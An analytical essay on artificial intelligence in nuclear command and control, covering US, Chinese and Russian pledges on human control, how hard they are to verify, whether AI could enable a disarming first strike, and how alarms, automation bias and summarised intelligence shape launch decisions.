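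China and the United States reached a narrower understanding on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments had held their first talks on AI that May but produced no joint statement. Washington had wanted to discuss managing competition, while Beijing had wanted relief from limits on technology. The November wording covers the decision but not the information behind it, so it would not rule out a neural network that sorts missile tracks. Scharre and Depp still call the understanding a valuable first step.

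In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to broader wording, saying that people should bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. Saalman treats this as a sign that the Chinese position may be shifting. China may equally have been repeating itself, since its diplomats used almost the same words at the United Nations in 2021 and the white paper addresses military AI in general. The lack of a specific nuclear commitment is weak evidence of a retreat, but it leaves the 2024 statement as China's only clear promise about nuclear weapons in particular.

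In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. Its sponsors wanted people to keep control and oversight of these systems until the weapons are abolished. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote is weak evidence that the United States plans to automate launches, because the resolution covered the whole command system and the country had already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

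Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made political statements on human control by early 2025, but Russia had not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin missed an obvious chance to close that gap. Their four-point declaration, as published by Xinhua, covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but does not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

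China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States had already affirmed the sentence about nuclear war in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), which added that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. The Shenzhen declaration repeats the sentence without that addition. Eight weeks after the 2022 statement, Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto higher readiness, which suggests that such statements do little to constrain a leader at war.

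On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* both rely on his account, and neither quotes a joint text.

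If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, where entanglement begins. It is also looser because it requires human involvement rather than control, and a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved but may not be in control. It does not define "major". Bessent also spoke of "SI" (super intelligence), the administration's preferred name for AI. A radar classifier is not superintelligent in any ordinary sense, so each side could decide for itself which software the promise covers.

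### Why the promises are hard to define and check

American officials use two standards. For conventional weapons, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a State Department advisory board urged the government in 2023 to resist the phrase "human control". The board argued that control implies supervising a weapon until it hits its target, which soldiers don't do with many guided munitions. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the policy, objects to the word "loop" for a similar reason. For nuclear weapons, officials use "control" and "loop" freely. Either standard may apply to a bomber or missile that can carry both kinds of warhead, depending on which kind is loaded.

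Human control can also fail without anyone breaking a promise. A duty officer with a few minutes to act may approve whatever recommendation appears on the screen, and a government could still report that a human had made the decision. Participants in the federation's 2025 workshop found no agreement on what the pledges mean in practice, and knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3.

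Promises about AI in nuclear command are harder to verify than limits on weapons. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and both countries could count silos in satellite images. Satellite images cannot show whether a command bunker runs a neural network. Letting foreign inspectors read the code would show them how to deceive it, and the next software update would make their findings obsolete.

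An uncheckable promise still carries some information, but less than its signatories suggest. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a state intends to let software launch without a human decision. Suppose also that a state that means to keep people in charge would sign a pledge nine times in ten, and that one planning otherwise would sign six times in ten because nobody can check. The probabilities after the state signs or refuses are then:

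P(automation | signs) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 3.4%

P(automation | refuses) = (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 17%

With these invented figures, a refusal moves the estimate far more than a signature does. The 17 percent would not fit Russia, however, because Moscow has other reasons to refuse, including its quarrel with the West over Ukraine. If Russia had a 50 percent chance of refusing without a plan to automate and a 60 percent chance with one, its refusal would raise the estimate only from 5 to about 6 percent.

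Some parts of the diplomacy are easier to observe. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng have met to create a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of AI-related threats, and journalists can report whether it convenes. A forecaster could ask whether the three Shenzhen signatories will hold a session on nuclear risk by the end of 2027, and whether any government will publish an agenda that includes AI. Saalman proposes starting with particular functions in particular weapons, where the public record is more even between countries than it is for doctrine. Officials could discuss what human control means for, say, an AI tool that predicts a glide vehicle's path, before arguing about command systems that neither side will describe.

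### A table to update

The table gives the likelihood that machine learning, as distinct from rule-based software, does routine operational work in each function as of December 2026. Only the intelligence fusion row includes systems outside formal NC3. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. "High" means above 80 percent, "medium" 40 to 80 percent and "low" below 40 percent; "unrated" means the public evidence is too thin for a useful estimate. The launch row instead gives the likelihood that software could launch nuclear weapons with no human decision, and there "low" means a few percent at most.

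| Function | Strongest public evidence | Grade | US | China | Russia | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Rule-based data fusion in the US; Chinese radar research | Inference; technical literature | Medium | Medium | Unrated | A contract or test report naming machine learning in an operational warning system |
| Intelligence fusion | Pentagon priorities as Scharre and Depp describe them; Chinese satellite orders | Inference; contract | High | High | Unrated | Evidence that nuclear commanders exclude its output |
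| Planning | Cotton's testimony about a "gap" | Official statement | Low | Low | Unrated | A Strategic Command budget line for AI planning tools |
| Communications | US Air Force list of candidate systems | Official statement | Low | Unrated | Unrated | A purchase of AI signal processing for nuclear radio links |
| Cyber defence | Progress that Scharre and Depp mention; a Chinese order from 2020 | Inference; contract | High | Medium | Unrated | A contract that names nuclear networks |
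| Maintenance and weapons research | US warhead agency's strategy; Chinese laboratory papers | Official statement; technical literature | High | Medium | Unrated | A cancelled programme or a safety ban |
| Launch | Statements on human control; Perimeter's human crew | Official statement; inference | Low | Low | Low | A defector's account, a leaked design or a change in declared policy |

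## Working out whether AI threatens the ability to retaliate

The United States and China have probably gone furthest with machine learning in intelligence fusion, which an attacker would also use to hunt for missiles. The worry is that software able to pick a missile launcher out of millions of satellite images could let one state destroy another's nuclear forces before they fire. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, counterforce. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is a disarming strike.

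### From the first image to the last explosion

The attacker has to find the enemy's weapons, identify them, track them until its own warheads arrive, strike them, and confirm that it destroyed them.

Finding silos takes little AI, because silos don't move and satellites can photograph them during construction. At most, software might infer from maintenance traffic which silos hold missiles. Mobile launchers are much harder to find. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that optical satellites can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time because of darkness and cloud. Radar satellites can see through both, but they collect far more data than analysts can read, so AI would help most by analyzing that data. Some command posts also move, but satellites can locate them by triangulating their radio signals.

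Software might help find submarines by separating faint engine noise from the background noise of the sea, or by searching radar images for the waves a submarine raises. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the radar method would work. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable wave.

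Identification means telling a launcher from a lorry or a decoy. Classifying images is one of the most mature uses of machine learning, and the US military has funded research on software that searches satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing a launch.

A mobile launcher can keep moving while analysts process its image and while the attacking missile is in flight. If each step takes 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where the satellite saw it by the time the missile arrives. Software that cut the processing to 5 minutes would reduce that radius to 35 kilometres and the area by about two-thirds. Software cannot shorten the flight, during which the launcher could still travel 30 kilometres.

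Ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive and cruise missiles take hours, so a mobile launcher can move before they land. An attacker could cover the whole area the launcher might have reached, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can switch roads or leave them. Even at 24 each, 100 launchers would require 2,400 warheads, and the United States has 1,770 deployed. The attacker could instead send the missile the launcher's new position in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead.

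Sensors on American navigation satellites can confirm where a warhead exploded, but not whether a launcher was there. Software could compare radar images from before and after the strike and suggest what to hit again, though a surviving crew may have fired by then.

### How many launchers survive

An attacker must find, identify, track and strike a launcher to destroy it, so its chances of success at each step multiply. If each is 97 percent, the attacker destroys a given launcher with a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent.

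If each of a force's 100 mobile launchers has a chance p of being destroyed, 100(1 − p) survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 97% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

For an even chance of complete success, the attacker needs to destroy each launcher with a probability of 99.3 percent.

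An attacker may not need to destroy every launcher if its missile defences can stop the survivors. If each launcher carries one warhead and defences intercept 80 percent of them, a generous assumption, the chance that nothing gets through in the 97 percent row rises from 5 percent to 55 percent. On the other hand, the attacked state may not need many survivors to deter an attack. Daryl Press, a political scientist who studies counterforce, describes an optimistic school of thought which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. His account appears in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a volume from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute.

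The assumption of independence matters more than any figure in the table. Launchers share radios, maintenance schedules and training, so one mistake can expose them all. Suppose the attacker has a 10 percent chance of destroying the whole force because its software recognises a signal that every launcher emits, and otherwise has an 89 percent chance of destroying each launcher. About 10 launchers still survive on average, as in the first row, but the chance that none survives rises from 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 10. A defender that knew only the average could not distinguish the two cases. Command posts are another shared weakness, because surviving launchers can't retaliate if no order reaches them.

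A shared failure can also be disastrous for the attacker. Suppose that in the 99 percent row there is a 10 percent chance that decoys fool the software and it finds only a quarter of the launchers. The chance of complete success falls only from 37 to 33 percent, but the average number of surviving launchers rises from 1 to 8, because 75 are left to fire back if the decoys work.

### An index of the incentive to strike first

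A leader considering a first strike also has to think about what happens if he waits. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation that works for the military, built a way to compare the two. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, call their criterion first-strike stability, which is crisis stability as it depends on each superpower's view of the other's motives. The index that Kent and Thaler published a year later, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, multiplies two ratios:

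I = (C₁/C₂ for side A) × (C₁/C₂ for side B)

C₁ is the cost of a war to a side that strikes first, and C₂ is the cost to a side that is struck first. They correspond to F and S in the simple model of crisis stability, so a low C₁/C₂ again means a strong temptation to strike first. Because the index is a product, a strong temptation on either side lowers it.

The cost covers the damage a side suffers and also the damage it wanted to inflict but could not. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, combines them in a weighted average:

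C = (D + L × U) / (1 + L)

D is the share of its cities and industry that the side loses, U is the share of the enemy's that it fails to destroy, and L is the weight it gives to hurting the enemy. Canavan assumes diminishing returns, so x warheads destroy a share 1 − e^(−kx) of the targets.

An example with invented numbers shows how the index behaves. Two equal sides have L at 0.3 and k at 0.01, which means that 100 warheads destroy 63 percent of the targets. Whoever strikes first lands 200 warheads on the other's cities and industry. The victim retaliates with 100 warheads, or with only 10 if the attacker has software that finds mobile launchers.

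| Who has the software | A's ratio | B's ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Only A | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Both sides | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

When only A has the software, B's ratio also falls, even though B's own weapons have not improved. B expects to lose most of its ability to retaliate if it waits, so it too has more reason to strike first. A paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, quotes the Cold War name for this spiral, the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

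Kent and colleagues found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and can reduce it, because the type of weapon and its basing matter more. In Canavan's model, with 1,000 three-warhead missiles on each side, the ratio is about 0.25 when each warhead is nearly certain to kill its target, and it reaches 1 when the kill probability falls to 40 percent. Better tracking raises that probability for mobile forces. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide missile defences on either side generally erode first-strike stability.

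The index is not a probability, so a value of 0.08 doesn't mean an 8 percent chance of war. It also leaves out most of a leader's thinking. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, another RAND report, argues that analysts usually give too much prominence to the vulnerability of weapons. Most of the paths to a first strike he describes involve desperation and fatalism, such as the belief that total war is inevitable and that going first is the only chance of survival, however small. The index uses averages, but a frightened leader may fix on the worst case or, if desperate, on the best case. Davis also points out that people other than national leaders might be able to launch, and that a crisis may involve more than two nations. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* covers crises among more than two nations by extending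 the calculation to coalitions.

Some of these omitted factors make war less likely than the index implies. Davis notes that political leaders are rarely awed by technical military calculations and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. A president told that three Chinese missiles would probably survive a first strike might well rule out the attack for that reason alone.

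### Why hiding may be getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that states are losing the ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Their evidence is strongest for silos. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. Greater accuracy also removes an obstacle to hitting a silo twice, because stray explosions no longer destroy the warheads that follow.

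The brief is more cautious about concealment. It concedes that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", but argues that the trend favours the searcher. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process and transmit their data much faster. Submarines are not necessarily safe either, because for parts of the Cold War the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

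Radar satellites have become much cheaper, which supports this argument. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 satellites for hunting mobile launchers. It would have cost at least $33 billion to build and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. ICEYE, a Finnish company, now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. A fleet of that size would need software to read its images.

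More recent writers combine these trends into a complete plan. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the newsletter author pimpale assumes that only a handful of submarines would be left to find. Submarine-launched missiles would reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, before the victim's leaders could order a launch, and missile defences would stop the few weapons that survived and were fired back. The plan is coherent, but it would have to work on the first attempt against an enemy that had spent years preparing for it.

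### What the hider can do

Lieber and Press illustrated the threat to mobile launchers with an analysis of North Korea's roads. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that by their own footnote the result does not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China. Lieber and Press's case on submarines rests on Cold War data, which show how vulnerable submarines were then. Nobody outside government can say how vulnerable they are now, because both sides keep the current performance of submarines and the forces that hunt them secret.

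A launcher that looks like an ordinary vehicle is hard for any sensor to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that no satellite image could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. Radio decoys are even cheaper. Generative AI could produce false transmissions that are difficult to tell from real ones, and a defender could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

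AI also gives the hider ways to attack the seeker's software directly. Researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. The same changes often work on other classifiers, so an attacker can develop them on a substitute model without seeing inside the real one. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but as of 2024 neither side had found a universal answer, according to Fetter and Sankaran.

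The attacker's larger problem is knowing whether its software works. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile at an oblique angle was tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. Today's software would probably do better on that test. But a defender can hold back its best decoys and disguises until a war, so the attacker can't train its software on them and won't find out how much they matter until its warheads are in flight. Because the 1991 Gulf War was conventional, American engineers had time to make the eleven software changes that the Patriot missile defence system needed to cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up unexpectedly.

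Hardening still helps, though less than it did. China has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts. If each warhead independently has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 percent chance. An attacker that sent two to each silo would use 640 warheads and have only a 4 percent chance of destroying every silo. Sending three to each would raise the chance to 73 percent but use 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed. An attacker that couldn't tell full silos from empty ones would have to hit them all. It would also have to find the mobile launchers and submarines.

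A state that hides its weapons can also make those that survive an attack harder to stop. American midcourse interceptors can't engage targets below an altitude of 100 kilometres, so they can't stop hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly at 40 to 50 kilometres. Large constellations of small communication satellites would help surviving crews receive their orders. Based on public evidence, the chance that any state could now remove all of Russia's or China's ability to retaliate is well below 1 percent. The chance is higher for a small arsenal such as North Korea's.

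### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese military researchers take the danger more seriously than this estimate would justify. On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, along with interviews with experts and former American officials. According to the summary in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, also suggested that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision to 90 seconds.

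Several people the newspaper interviewed described the fear in ways that match the arithmetic above. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing worries that the United States could strike as soon as a weapon leaves its hiding place or begins to move, according to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the article. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China has to consider whether, in an extreme case, Washington could combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Jacob Stokes, an analyst at an American think tank, cited the American lead in advanced chips as another worry.

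None of this is evidence that the United States can find China's missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review does not show that AI can already locate them, particularly the mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Chinese researchers know more about American ambitions than about American results, so they would probably have written much the same papers whether or not the software worked. The papers should barely change a forecaster's estimate of American capability. They are better evidence of Chinese perceptions, though researchers have reasons to stress threats that justify their work and may not share the leadership's views.

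Evidence of a capability might be a test in which software found launchers whose crews were trying to hide with tactics the developers had never seen. It might also be a radar constellation that covered China's deployment areas almost continuously, or a long-range missile that could accept a new target in flight. The missile would be the hardest to conceal, since the United States would have to test it and deploy it in large numbers.

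### How fear changes forces

A state plans its forces around the kill probability it fears, whether or not the enemy can achieve it. In the example above, if B wrongly believes that A has the tracking software, B will calculate its ratio as 0.59 instead of 0.69 and feel that extra pressure in a crisis, even though A's weapons have not changed.

A small rise in the share of launchers a government fears losing can justify a tenfold build-up. A government that wants ten launchers to survive needs 100 if it expects to lose 90 percent of them, 333 if it expects to lose 97 percent, and 1,000 if it expects to lose 99 percent. The other side sees only the new launchers, may take them for preparation to attack, and adds warheads to target them. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the fear could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to reach about 1,000 warheads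 by 2030.

AI can't explain all of that build-up. UDN dates the start of Xi Jinping's expansion to about ten years ago, well before most of these studies, and describes its purpose as ensuring that enough missiles survive a first strike. Political motives also matter. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese leaders want, above all, American acceptance of China's political system. If so, proof that American software could not find any launchers might slow China's expansion without ending it.

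Building launchers takes years, but a government can change its launch policy much faster. Suppose China has 100 launchers and could fire 80 of them between a warning and the first impact. If it expected to lose 90 percent by waiting, launching on warning would increase its retaliation eightfold, from 10 missiles to 80. If it expected to lose 99 percent, the increase would be eightyfold. Launching on warning risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, but that risk stays the same however much the government fears for its launchers. A government that grows more afraid of losing its launchers therefore has more reason to launch on warning, even if its warning system gets no better.

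Washington would find it hard to convince Beijing that the United States can't find China's launchers. To prove it, Washington would have to reveal how it looks for them, and China would suspect that it was holding something back. The United States could more credibly give up something visible, such as missiles that accept new targets in flight, because China could watch for tests.

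## Working out how AI changes warning, decision time and judgement

Leaders deciding whether to launch on warning have only the minutes between detection and impact. Analysts disagree about whether AI would give them more of that time to think. Optimists expect software to read sensor data and intelligence faster than people can, so that leaders understand the situation sooner and have longer to consider it. Pessimists expect leaders to decide faster instead, because they will be inclined to act on an analysis that looks finished and because their adversaries are speeding up too.

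### More time or a faster decision

At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, some participants wanted AI to give leaders more time to decide. Others worried that AI analysis would encourage leaders to act sooner, which would speed up the conflict and leave less time to decide.

The rough timeline for an American launch shows how both could be right. In a 30-minute attack, it gives the president 15 minutes to decide and allows six for assessment and conference calls. Software that cut those six minutes to two would give him 19. But he would gain those four minutes only if they were left for his decision, and a military with faster analysis may also come to expect a faster answer. General Cotton, as quoted by Shanahan, told the Senate in 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", which is different from giving someone longer to decide.

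If the missile takes only 15 minutes to arrive, the same software gives the president four minutes to decide where he previously had none. That isn't clearly an improvement, because a government that previously had to wait for the impact could now launch on warning, and the warning could be a false alarm.

The pessimists include the two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by bringing in AI and other technologies, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. UDN calls this a hypothetical scenario. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* places the change before the launch order, in the information that reaches the decision-makers. The press accounts mention no test and don't list the steps that would get shorter, so the figure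 is a projection about another country's system.

Ninety seconds is hard to believe as an estimate of how fast the United States could respond to an attack, because Blair estimates that silo missiles take five minutes to launch after the president's order. The researchers' 15 to 30 minutes is also the warning time that Hays gives for an intercontinental attack, so they may have mistaken a missile's flight time for the length of the decision. The 90-second figure makes more sense if it covers only choosing and approving a target in an American attack that officers had already prepared. Beijing fears something close to this, a strike on a launcher as soon as it leaves its hiding place.

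The figure can do harm even if it is wrong. Participants in the federation's workshop warned that states may assume the worst about each other, including that a rival has connected its early warning to automated launch. A Chinese planner who believed American decisions took 90 seconds would want faster Chinese decisions, and American planners would then see China speeding up.

Leaders would have more than minutes to make many nuclear decisions. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky identify five decisions that a leader might face as a regional war escalates, from sending a nuclear signal to all-out attack. Their report, *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022), argues that leaders deliberate more when they have more time, and that technology alone rarely determines what they do. In a war that lasts weeks, AI would affect these decisions mainly by changing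 the pace of the conventional fighting. The federation's workshop also noted that governments can gain decision time without AI. A state that gave up launch on warning, for example, would gain far more than four minutes.

### What an alarm is worth

Better information should help more reliably than speed. How much it helps depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 quiet windows, each an hour long. It would then raise a false alarm about once a year. If p is the chance of an attack in a given hour before the alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance afterwards:

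P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

On an ordinary day, p might be one in a million per hour, or a little under 1 percent a year. The numerator is then 0.00000099 and the denominator about 0.000101, so an alarm means about a 1 percent chance of attack. Over a million hours, the detector would give about 100 false alarms and one real one. If a crisis raises p to 1 percent, the numerator is 0.0099 and the denominator 0.009999, and the same alarm means about a 99 percent chance of attack.

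The detector is the same in both cases. An officer who had read only its specifications would be badly wrong in the first case, as would an officer in the second who had learned over the years that alarms are nearly always false.

A 1 percent chance in each hour represents a very severe crisis, since it adds up to 21 percent over a day. The table also includes a milder crisis and varies the rate of false alarms.

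| Chance of attack before the alarm | False alarm in 1 of 100,000 windows | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

AI could move a warning system from the table's middle column to its left one by recognising more of the things that look like missiles but aren't, and so raising fewer false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change the figures in the table. The reduction in false alarms is also the only one of the two improvements that engineers can measure in peacetime.

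The right-hand column is the main concern in a crisis. Engineers estimate the false-alarm rate from quiet periods, but in a war many conventional missiles are in flight, and an enemy may be jamming radars or feeding them false data. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 just as the chance of attack rose to 1 percent, an alarm would mean a 50 percent chance of attack, but an officer using the peacetime rate would put it at 99 percent. Machine learning makes this mistake more likely because it can fail on unfamiliar data without visible signs.

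A second sensor helps greatly if it fails independently. On an ordinary day, an alarm from a second such detector would raise the chance of attack from 1 percent to about 99 percent. But if both feeds pass through the same software, and one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also appears on the second as a result, two alarms would mean only about a 9 percent chance. This is a reason to keep infrared and radar data separate until people have looked at each, even if fusing them earlier would save a minute.

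### People who rely on an aid

These calculations assume that a person will weigh the alarm as evidence. The person may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a computer aid biases decisions in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using 80 students who watched instruments in a simulated flight. Half had an aid that flagged events and recommended actions, and it was usually right. On six occasions the aid failed to flag an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of these events, compared with 97 percent for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were reliable.

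Professionals make the same errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 20 percent correctly, and even the very experienced ones only 45 percent.

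Neither experiment resembles a nuclear warning centre. Warning officers drill constantly and work in teams, and the stakes give them strong reason to doubt an alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. But the senior radiologists got some protection from having seen many real cases, and no warning officer can have that experience. Participants in the federation's workshop also feared that people who rely on software lose the ability to work without it, though some thought AI might correct human biases by presenting more balanced facts.

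Automation bias can cancel the benefit of a better detector. Suppose a false alarm occurs in one window in 10,000 and officers catch nine in ten before they reach the president, so he receives a false warning in one window in 100,000. New software then cuts false alarms tenfold. If officers stay as sceptical as before, false warnings to the president also fall tenfold. If they come to trust the software and catch only half, the false warnings he receives fall by half. If they catch none, he receives as many as before, and the officers are more confident in each one. Anyone assessing a new warning system therefore needs to know how its operators behave when it is wrong. A government could find out by including false alarms in exercises without telling the operators.

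### What reaches the leader

Software can also sway a decision without recommending anything. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, told The New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch. In Bayesian terms, software used earlier in the process sets p, the probability assigned to an attack before the alarm sounds, and p mattered more than anything else in the table.

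An invented example shows how this can happen with no false statements. Ten reports about a rival arrive during a crisis. Two are alarming, and each is five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if not. Eight are reassuring, and each is 0.7 times as likely. An analyst who read all ten would multiply the odds of attack by 5² × 0.7⁸, or about 1.4, so the reports would roughly cancel out. A system that picks the three most significant reports chooses both alarming ones and one reassuring one, which together multiply the odds by 17.5. If the chance of attack began at 1 in 10,000 and the detector then sounded, someone who read all ten reports would put it at 59 percent, and someone who read only the summary would put it at 95 percent.

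A human adviser could choose the same three reports, but a leader would know that the adviser was involved and could ask what he left out. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they see, because a language model's summary can pass from one assessment into the next with no label. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would help, but it would have to include what the software discarded, and an officer would need time to read that. Two Chinese military institutes raised a similar concern this year, warning that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions along the whole chain of command, according to Clubic.

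Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants more AI at this stage. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes AI models of Chinese leaders that would estimate how Beijing would react to an American strike. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons, and the model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several, and people would still make the decision.

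Peters argues that if AI can predict reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. That may be true, but nobody can check whether AI predicts nuclear responses better, because no country has ever had to decide whether to answer a strike of this kind with a nuclear weapon. Nobody could show that 10 percent was a better estimate than 3 or 30. The list of outcomes also leaves out China dispersing its nuclear missiles or attacking American satellites, and a commander who reads four options is unlikely to think hard about a fifth. It would be safer to ask the same model for reactions that the staff had overlooked, because officers can judge for themselves whether a suggestion is plausible.

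### Targeting at speed in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers evidence on oversight at speed, though from conventional targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days. Staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing target lists could take hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

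On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The fullest account of the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former American officials. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises its findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and images from 2018 showed a football field and painted buildings. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

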